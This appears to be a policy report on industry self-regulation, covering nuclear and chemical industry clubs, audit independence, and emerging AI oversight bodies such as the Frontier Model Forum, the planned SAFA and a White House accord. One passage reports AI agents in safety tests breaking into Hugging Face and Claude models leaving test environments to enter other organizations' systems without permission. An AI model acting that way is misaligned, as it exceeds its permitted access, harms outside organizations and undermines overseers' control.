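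Ownership also changed starting in the late 1990s, when utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at the sold plants with changes at the others over the same period. For example, if emergency shutdowns fell by two a year at the sold plants and by one and a half at the rest, the estimated effect of the sale would be a drop of half a shutdown a year.

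She found that safety was, if anything, better at the sold plants. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and less radiation exposure among workers, although these events are so rare that the estimates are imprecise. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) suggested that the new owners maintained their plants better because they lost profits whenever a reactor stopped, whereas a traditional utility could often recover its costs from customers. She warned that this incentive depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that it may disappear when a plant is about to retire.

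The finding is now less certain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on unplanned reactor shutdowns, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Most of the rise in output came before 2001, when the typical plant was sold, so restructuring can't explain most of the long-term improvement. INPO inspected both groups of plants, so comparing them can't measure INPO's effect.

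INPO points to problems that eased after it intervened. In 2016, for example, it noticed that operators were making more basic errors. It visited more than 20 sites over the next two years, and performance improved. But INPO tends to step in when a problem is unusually bad, and some of those problems would have eased anyway. Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's influence and found it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

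The best reason to think INPO helped is that it does things the NRC mostly doesn't. It brings in experts from competing companies, criticizes corporate management and shares the details of a failure within days. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But Nieh has an interest in praising the industry's self-oversight, since he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections. INPO probably deserves a substantial share of the credit for making plants safer, but nobody has convincingly measured how much.

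### What INPO missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant rapidly, as at Three Mile Island.

The corrosion had been developing for years, and INPO evaluated plants about every two years, so its teams had almost certainly visited during that time. In its 2007 report, INPO called the discovery a "defining moment" and blamed a weak safety culture at the plant. The report leaves out INPO's earlier scores for Davis-Besse, which are confidential and so hard for outsiders to check. Either the evaluators missed a serious decline, or they gave the plant poor scores and INPO failed to get it to act, as at Peach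 Bottom.

The NRC didn't prevent the damage either. It had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to let it run until February 2002. Having two organizations inspect a plant offers less protection than it seems to when both rely on information from its operator.

INPO then told every US plant to discuss the case with its managers, review its own safety culture and investigate any unusual condition it couldn't explain. In 2003, it began special visits to look for leaks and corrosion of this kind. INPO reports that plants now tend to find such damage before a leak starts.

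### The reactor startups

INPO's authority has depended on every operator being a member, but advanced reactor companies may not join. In July 2026, TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, became the first to do so. Others have joined only INPO's supplier program, which had 11 reactor vendors in April. INPO had also signed confidentiality agreements with seven other companies and begun talks with five more.

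The holdouts included several companies in the Energy Department's pilot program for new reactors. Oklo hoped to join the supplier program, but an adviser to Aalo Atomics told Camacho that it was too early to commit to a system designed for much larger plants. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that startups question any expense that doesn't directly help them make money. They are also wary of sharing information with competitors because they have designs to protect.

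Some of these objections are reasonable. A small reactor contains less radioactive material, so an accident might do less damage. A team of 25 could also be a heavy burden for a company with few employees. INPO replies that people make similar mistakes in any plant, and that much of the equipment outside the reactor is the same. It has already worked with a gas-cooled reactor in China, and it has set up a committee to hear what newcomers need.

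A pilot program lets reactor developers get approval from the Energy Department. Three participants had already started a nuclear chain reaction by July, according to the American Nuclear Society's report *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*. In January, INPO still hadn't decided what role it would play in the program.

Startups will have more reason to cooperate with INPO as they move toward selling power. Those that seek a conventional NRC license must meet the federal training rule, and INPO is already adapting its accreditation process for them. Insurers will also want evidence that startups can run a reactor safely. But the NRC plans to cut its inspections, partly because the existing industry polices itself so well, and that reasoning doesn't apply to companies that stay outside INPO.

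## Do members of industry clubs do less harm than non-members?

The chemical industry offers a better test of self-regulation than nuclear power, where every US operator belongs to INPO. Only some chemical companies joined the Responsible Care program, but plants both inside and outside it had to report their toxic releases to the government. None of the main studies found that members cut pollution more than similar non-members, and the strongest one found that membership made pollution worse. But members may have had fewer accidents, and certification under a different program, ISO 14001, seems to have helped plants obey the law.

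### Why a simple comparison misleads

Even if a club has no effect on pollution, its members may pollute more or less than non-members because of which plants chose to join. This is called a selection effect. For example, half the plants in an industry might each release 60 tons of a pollutant a year, and the other half 100. If the cleaner plants join because they can meet the club's standard cheaply, members will release 40% less than non-members. If the dirtier plants join to shield themselves from criticism, members will release 67% more.

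Comparing how much members and non-members improve is better but can still mislead. Dirty plants often have cheap ways to cut pollution that clean plants have already used. Suppose the dirty plants would go from 100 tons to 80 anyway, and the clean ones from 60 to 54. If only the dirty plants belonged to a club, the club would seem to have doubled the rate of improvement, from 10% to 20%. Chance can produce the same pattern, because a plant that looks dirty in the year of an accidental release will usually look cleaner the next year.

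The EPA's 33/50 program shows how hard such figures are to interpret. By the agency's count, participants reduced their releases of the targeted chemicals by 49% between 1991 and 1994, while other companies reduced theirs by 30%. But Coglianese and Nash's *Government Clubs* (2008) points out that the EPA had first invited the companies with the largest releases. To join, a manager only had to write a short letter promising to reduce at least one chemical by any amount, and the agency never checked whether the company did. The data are also doubtful because companies estimate their own releases, and a plant can stop reporting a chemical once it uses less than a certain amount. That loophole may account for as much as 40% of the reported reductions.

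Comparing industries that have codes with industries that don't would be even more misleading. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. Codes would therefore look harmful even if they worked, so the better studies compare plants within one industry.

### Responsible Care and pollution

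In the 1990s, Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the trade association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

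The first large study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's releases from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual releases were above or below the prediction.

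Members were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more relative to their industries. The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership in 1989, so many of the program's first participants had joined the association before the program existed. That makes it less clear that dirty companies joined for cover. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left to protect their reputations.

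Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left. But few companies did either, so this comparison relied on little data. Neither analysis showed any sign that the program helped.

The toxicity-weighted releases of the industry as a whole fell by nearly half. After 1990, however, members improved no faster than they had before, while non-members began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned public attention toward companies that stayed out. If so, the program helped make non-members cleaner, but a comparison between members and non-members counts that benefit against it.

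Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method relies on companies joining with all their plants at once. Suppose local politicians in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care now requires less extra work, because Dow has to do some of it anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. Economists call such pressures instrumental variables, and researchers can use them to estimate the effect of membership without simply comparing companies that wanted to join with companies that didn't.

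Membership was estimated to raise a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with what it would otherwise have been. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions. A plausible explanation is that companies used membership as a substitute for cleaning up, since it relieved some of the pressure on them.

The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't lower its cleanup costs in Louisiana, which may be wrong. The result also depends on how the study is set up. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, and most of its estimates showed no significant effect in either direction. It is therefore fairly well established that the program failed to reduce pollution, but less certain that it increased pollution.

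### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers reached a more favorable result on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants.

In the raw figures, members' plants had more serious accidents than other plants. Slides that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran prepared on the study put the rates at 1.59 and 1.12 per 100 plants a year. An accident counted as serious if it killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital. The favorable estimate therefore depends on the claim that members ran far more dangerous plants, which would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the program.

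To support that claim, the study used another pressure to join. Federal law already required companies to cut certain hazardous air pollutants, so companies that released a lot of them could meet the program's pollution code at little extra cost. This gave those companies a reason to join that was supposedly unrelated to safety. But plants that handle such chemicals might be more prone or less prone to accidents than other plants, even after the study adjusted for size, inspections and type of business.

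The estimates are also imprecise. The sample contained only 304 accidents, and the main result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the estimated benefit shrank to 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. That would still be a cut of roughly 30%, but it is less than a quarter of the main estimate.

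A club might prevent accidents without reducing pollution for several reasons. An explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and raises its insurance costs, so the company gains much of the benefit of preventing one. Managers can often do this by being more careful, and workers have a strong reason to help. Cutting pollution may require expensive new equipment, and the law didn't restrict some of the chemicals. This fits the theory that a club protects outsiders best when its members would share the outsiders' losses.

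### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care's critics blamed the lack of outside checks, and the industry responded. By October 2002, it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Certification by outside auditors became mandatory for members in 2005. King wrote in an article for the Tuck School of Business that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the program fulfill its promise.

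Two later studies compared how members' plants and other chemical plants changed after 2005, and neither found the improvement.

| Study | Sample, 1996–2010 | What it measured | Effect of certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* | 821 plants | Emissions | None that they could detect |
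| Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* | 1,136 plants | Likelihood and severity of accidents | Not statistically significant |

Neither study proves that certification was useless. Serious accidents are so rare that even a worthwhile reduction could be hard to detect. Companies also knew before 2005 that auditors were coming, and any improvements they made early would fall in the "before" period. Still, two overlapping research teams looked at different outcomes, allowed for selection and found no evidence that certification helped.

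The design of the audits may explain why. The auditors certified that a company had a proper management system rather than measuring its emissions. Companies also hired their own auditors.

### Expulsion and who joins

In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared members of four programs with non-members. Some programs attracted environmental leaders and others attracted laggards. Trade associations that have expelled members seem better at avoiding an influx of poor performers.

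Four programs are too few to show that expulsion made the difference, because they covered different industries and had different rules. The comparison is also better evidence of who joined than of whether members improved. A club that admits only companies that are already clean can have an excellent record without preventing any harm. Potoski and Prakash add in their review that a program full of laggards may do more good than one full of leaders, if it gets the laggards to change.

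Expulsion is therefore most useful as a threat to members that could improve but would rather not. In the 1990s, Responsible Care had a policy of expelling companies that persistently ignored its codes, but the threat existed only on paper.

### ISO 14001 and the law

The most encouraging evidence from a voluntary program comes from ISO 14001. A certified plant must review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and have a plan to fix problems. Setting up and auditing this system could cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. The standard requires only a commitment to improve and a system for doing so, not lower emissions or even a good legal record.

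Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 US plants subject to air pollution rules, 151 of which had been certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each plant spent in violation. Because plants chose whether to join, they first estimated each plant's likelihood of joining from its size, location, past violations and inspections, and then adjusted the comparison. Plants with middling compliance records were the most likely to join, while those that always or never complied were the least likely.

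By one estimate, certification reduced the time a plant spent in violation by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. The reduction was slightly smaller among plants with perfect prior records, as one would expect if the program helps most at plants with problems to fix.

Most of this effect comes from the adjustment for selection. Certified plants were in violation 11.4% of the time and other plants 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. The larger figure implies that certified plants would have been in violation more than 18% of the time without the program. That is possible, since they tended to be large plants that inspectors visited often. But the estimate depends partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its legal record only by influencing whether it joins, and a plant that pollutes heavily might break the rules more often for other reasons.

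Potoski and Prakash also lacked data on other voluntary programs that the plants had joined, which might explain part of the result. Better compliance with the law also doesn't necessarily mean less pollution. However, their later review cites studies from the United States, Japan, Turkey, Israel and India in which modest environmental improvements followed the adoption of ISO 14001.

It is unclear why ISO 14001 worked when Responsible Care didn't. Potoski and Prakash think that ISO 14001's outside audits discourage cheating, while its management system catches violations that companies commit out of ignorance. The later studies of Responsible Care weaken the explanation about audits, because adding them to that program made no measurable difference. The two programs may also differ less than they appear to, because researchers judged ISO 14001 mainly by violations of the law and Responsible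 Care by pollution and accidents.

Companies with the same certificate can also comply to different degrees. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified companies in China chose how fully to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties the companies expected. Companies may worry less about an auditor who visits once a year than about a large customer that can cancel its orders.

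### When regulators are watching

Regulators can provide similar pressure. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the EPA under a policy that offers lower penalties to companies that police themselves. Short and Toffel examined which of them went on to comply better with the law.

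Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitment to police themselves when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because companies in trouble make promises whether or not they can keep them. Plants with poor records, where self-policing could do the most good, were also less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

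These plants policed themselves individually rather than through a club, and regulators don't inspect plants at random. Even so, the finding complicates economic models in which the threat of government action is enough to make an industry behave. A threat may get companies to promise to police themselves, but regulators then have to keep checking that they do.

### Who should choose and pay the inspector?

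The best evidence on inspectors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting types of plant must submit an audit to the state regulator every year. Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed how about half of 473 plants were audited. These plants were chosen by lottery. For two years, the researchers assigned their auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements as a check, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. The other plants kept the normal system.

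A lottery decided which plants got the new system, so selection can't explain the results. Under the normal system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding better auditors.

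The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants typically differ). The worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report, made the largest cuts.

The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to random assignment and how much to the fee, the repeat checks or the bonuses. The audit scheme also differed from a club because a state regulator received the reports and could punish violators. Accurate reports to a trade association without that power might have changed little.

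The results nevertheless help explain why Responsible Care's outside certification may have disappointed. An outside auditor isn't independent if the company can replace him. Industry can still pay for inspections, as long as the money goes into a common fund and someone else chooses the inspector. FINRA and INPO come close to this, because their members pay a central body and can't choose a more lenient examiner. This protects inspectors from pressure by any one firm, but members can still act together to cut the budget or weaken the standards.

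### Which features go with lower harm?

The evidence is strongest for inspectors who don't depend on the firm they inspect, because it comes from a randomized experiment. Outside certification without that independence has a mixed record. ISO 14001 appears to have worked, but researchers could not detect any benefit from Responsible Care.

An active regulator is probably just as important. In both the Gujarat audits and ISO 14001 in the United States, the government could punish violations, and self-policing worked better where inspectors came often. But the EPA also regulated Responsible Care's members, so having a regulator is not enough if the law doesn't cover the harm.

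Clubs that are willing to expel members seem to keep out companies that want only the reputation membership brings, though the evidence for this is weaker. The type of harm also matters, since the one benefit researchers have linked to Responsible Care is fewer accidents, which cost the companies themselves money.

King and Lenox thought penalties should come from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier or the press. Outsiders can be informed only if someone collects the facts. Researchers could judge Responsible Care because a 1986 law made chemical plants publish their toxic releases, whether or not they were members. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

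## What oversight clubs have AI developers built or proposed?

Most leading AI developers pay for a shared safety organization, the Frontier Model Forum, but it doesn't inspect anyone. In 2026, three of them began planning a stricter body modeled on FINRA. Six companies also signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that has deadlines but no penalties.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It is a nonprofit that its members fund. To join, a company must build frontier models and show a commitment to making them safe.

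The Forum supports safety research, works out good practices and helps its members share information. Its founders and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into an AI Safety Fund for outside researchers.

In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement on sharing information about attacks on AI systems, worrying new capabilities, and exploitable flaws, such as a way around a model's safeguards.

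Information of this kind is a textbook club good. Suppose each of six members finds ten different flaws a year that affect everyone's models. If they all share, each member knows of 60 flaws, while an outsider that finds ten knows of only those ten. But a member that keeps its own discoveries secret while the others share also knows of 60. The Forum can exclude companies that don't join, but stopping members from free-riding on one another is harder.

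The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) requires its members to report failures. The Frontier Model Forum has no inspectors and can't make a member test a model, delay a release or pay a fine.

### Hassabis's plan

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a stronger organization in July 2026 that would test the most powerful AI systems before companies released them. He wrote that the money should "likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The organization would need a lot of money to attract skilled staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests require.

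Hassabis modeled his proposal for this body on FINRA. He wanted the United States to lead it but didn't want a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese market report that dates his proposal to July 14.

Within days, there were reports of a White House plan to put an AI regulator under the SEC. Google proposed its own design, the Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), in the paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*.

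The White House drafted an executive order for a body that government and industry would run together, but the order stalled, and reports differ on why. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. In the Chinese financial news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. Both accounts could be true, since the two executives may have influenced officials.

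The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. In DeMarzo's model of self-regulation, the industry also sets standards first, but it knows that the government will step in if they are too weak. In 李's account, the White House made no such threat.

### Who wanted a new body, and who didn't

The companies that wanted a standards body were under growing pressure to show that they could control their models. In one safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share code and models. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident. These failures gave the companies a shared reputation problem like the one chemical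 firms had after Bhopal.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all supported him. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Altman also asked for national and international standards in a speech to the UN Security Council on September 23.

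Huang objected to the fears behind these proposals, calling predictions that AI would destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science". President Trump, who opposed new federal legislation, dismissed warnings about the risks as "hoaxes". Zuckerberg had also questioned the case for new AI rules.

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI developer, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Some people in the industry also worried that companies that release their models openly could face a new barrier to entry without having any say in the standards. These companies may also have few sales over which to spread the cost of an audit, because they give their models away.

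These objections follow Stigler's argument that established firms use regulation to keep competitors out. Gomez has a commercial interest in making that argument, just as the three large developers have an interest in writing the rules.

Other critics thought the industry's own oversight would be too weak. Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions just to answer public concern.

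### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

SAFA would have four main tasks:

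- supporting tests of new models by outside organizations before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- deciding what qualifications an independent auditor needs.

The companies hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing. Some members of the group planning SAFA thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models, and wanted to add to its tests. Nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

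Membership was also undecided. According to 李, the planners didn't expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models. SAFA would set thresholds for which models need evaluation, so its standards could apply to these companies later if their models became capable enough. The founders would therefore have considerable influence over which competitors faced scrutiny.

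The planners had considered well-known outsiders for the top posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. 金融界 reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies hadn't yet contacted some of the candidates.

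As of September 28, SAFA was still a plan, and the companies hadn't said how it would enforce its standards. Unlike FINRA, SAFA would start with no law requiring membership and no agency able to overrule it.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29, President Trump signed an agreement at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

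Duball calls the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord isn't only about machines that outperform people at everything.

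Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
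2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large companies manage risk in a similar way, with one group running the controls, others checking them and the board overseeing both. The approach can catch a careless manager, but it depends on the board wanting to know about problems. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to its board. The four steps don't require the company to tell the public or its competitors what the auditor found.

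The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practices. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that they accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. For now, the agreement creates no legal duties, and neither side announced a way to enforce it.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to be "policing each other" because a failure would put their businesses at stake. But the agreement gives them no way to do this. They can't inspect one another's models or expel a company that breaks its promises.

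Zuckerberg and Huang signed the Joint Commitment after opposing a new regulator. They may have done so partly because it created no outside body that could delay a product, and because the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, as Associated Press found. Zuckerberg called it a start and said it wouldn't be the only thing the companies did.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute commentary, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a step toward self-regulation that left other questions unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" because the damage from hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between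 developers would reduce the risks.

### From promises to deadlines

The government has since set up an office to follow the agreement, though not a regulator. On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, chairs it. He knows FINRA's system because he ran the SEC, which supervises FINRA, during Trump's first term.

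*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It also began work with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That deadline would fall around mid-February 2027.

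The Joint Commitment originally had no dates. On December 3, the task force and the six companies met and agreed on the following schedule (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
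| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene its independent board committee to check whether the company is keeping its commitments |

The companies therefore had four weeks to hire an auditor, but the auditor had no deadline for finishing. The last deadline is even looser, because the companies only "aim" to meet it, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

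The standards are due a month after the auditors. They are also internal, so unless the six companies agree on common standards, one could set itself a much easier test than another. An auditor could then truthfully report that both had met their standards. Responsible Care's audits had a similar weakness because they covered management systems, not emissions.

As of December 6, the schedule remained voluntary and none of the deadlines had passed.

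### Two designs that rely on a statute

*Lawfare*, an online publication about law and national security, has published a design for a supervised SRO for AI. Like FINRA and unlike SAFA, it would have government oversight. An agency could reject a weak standard that members had voted for, and a newcomer that the SRO punished unfairly could appeal to someone who doesn't work for its competitors.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked in the White House, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a government commission license private organizations to certify AI developers. The certifiers would have to be independent of the industry, publish their standards and audit each developer regularly. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing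 its models.

The protection wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and a certifier could withdraw it from one that stopped meeting the standards. The commission would review the certifiers and could revoke the license of any that ignored violations. This is meant to stop certifiers from competing for business by being lenient.

A variation on the earlier ten-firm example shows the exchange between developers and the public. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of an incident that would cost it 20 and cause 60 in harm to other people, and courts would make it pay for half of that harm. Its expected cost is 5 a year, with 2 from its own losses and 3 from lawsuits. Certification costs 3 and halves the risk. Without legal protection, certification would save the developer only 2.5, so it would decline. With protection, its total cost would fall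 to 4 (3 for certification and 1 for its own losses), so it would join.

In this example, certification leaves the people at risk no better or worse off. Without it, they suffer an average of 6 a year in harm and recover 3. With it, they suffer 3 and recover nothing from the developer. If the certifier's standards were too weak to cut the risk by half, these people would be worse off, unless they could collect from the customer who misused the model.

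### Which of these are clubs?

The table compares the two arrangements that already exist with three proposals. SAFA also stands in for Hassabis's plan, from which it grew.

| | Legal basis | Funding | Who governs | Who must join | Powers | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum** | None beyond members' agreements | Member companies | Member companies | Nobody | Can't compel members to act | Research and guidance, but not what members share in confidence |
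| **SAFA, as planned in September** | None | Mostly industry, under Hassabis's original plan | Three founding companies, perhaps with outsiders in top posts | Undecided | Would set standards and auditors' qualifications, and might test models; penalties undecided | Undecided |
| **Joint Commitment** | A voluntary agreement | Each company pays for its own controls and auditor | Each company's board, while a federal task force follows progress | Nobody; six companies signed | None | The agreement and each company's plan for controls |
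| **Supervised SRO (*Lawfare*)** | Statute | Member companies | A private body that an agency can overrule | Depends on the statute | Rules and penalties, subject to review | Depends on the statute |
| **Private certifiers (Ball)** | Statute | Probably developers' fees | Licensed certifiers, under a government commission | Nobody | Can grant or withdraw certification, and with it legal protection | The certifiers' standards |

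The Frontier Model Forum is a club in the strict sense. Its members fund it, share information that all of them can use, and can keep that information from outsiders. It isn't an SRO, because it doesn't check whether members follow its guidance. Its published research is a public good that any developer can use without joining.

For now, the Joint Commitment consists of six companies making the same promises and meeting to discuss them. It isn't a club, because the companies have no common budget or inspector. Companies that didn't sign, such as Amazon and Microsoft, lose nothing specific and also benefit from any reassurance the agreement gives the public.

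A supervised SRO would also be a club if the statute gave members something that nonmembers couldn't have. For brokers, that benefit is the right to do business with the public. An AI equivalent could be the right to release a frontier model.

The legal protection Ball's certifiers would sell is a club good, because one developer's protection doesn't reduce another's and uncertified developers don't get it. But developers would be customers with no vote on the standards, so this would be private regulation but not self-regulation.

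SAFA would be an SRO if it checked its members against its standards. It would also be a club if it could withhold something valuable from non-members, such as a seal of approval that large customers or insurers insisted on. Otherwise, a developer could follow whichever of SAFA's published standards it liked without helping Google, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for SAFA.

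## Would US law allow an AI developers' club?

AI developers could probably share incident reports and write safety standards together without breaking US law. They would have a much weaker legal case if they agreed among themselves to delay their models, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Congress could instead give a club power over releases, but the Constitution limits how much public power a private body may hold. Close supervision by a government agency helps with both problems.

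### Safety and the Sherman Act

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Courts usually judge safety standards under this more lenient rule. A shared test can help customers compare models, and it lets an unknown developer show that its model is as safe as Google's.

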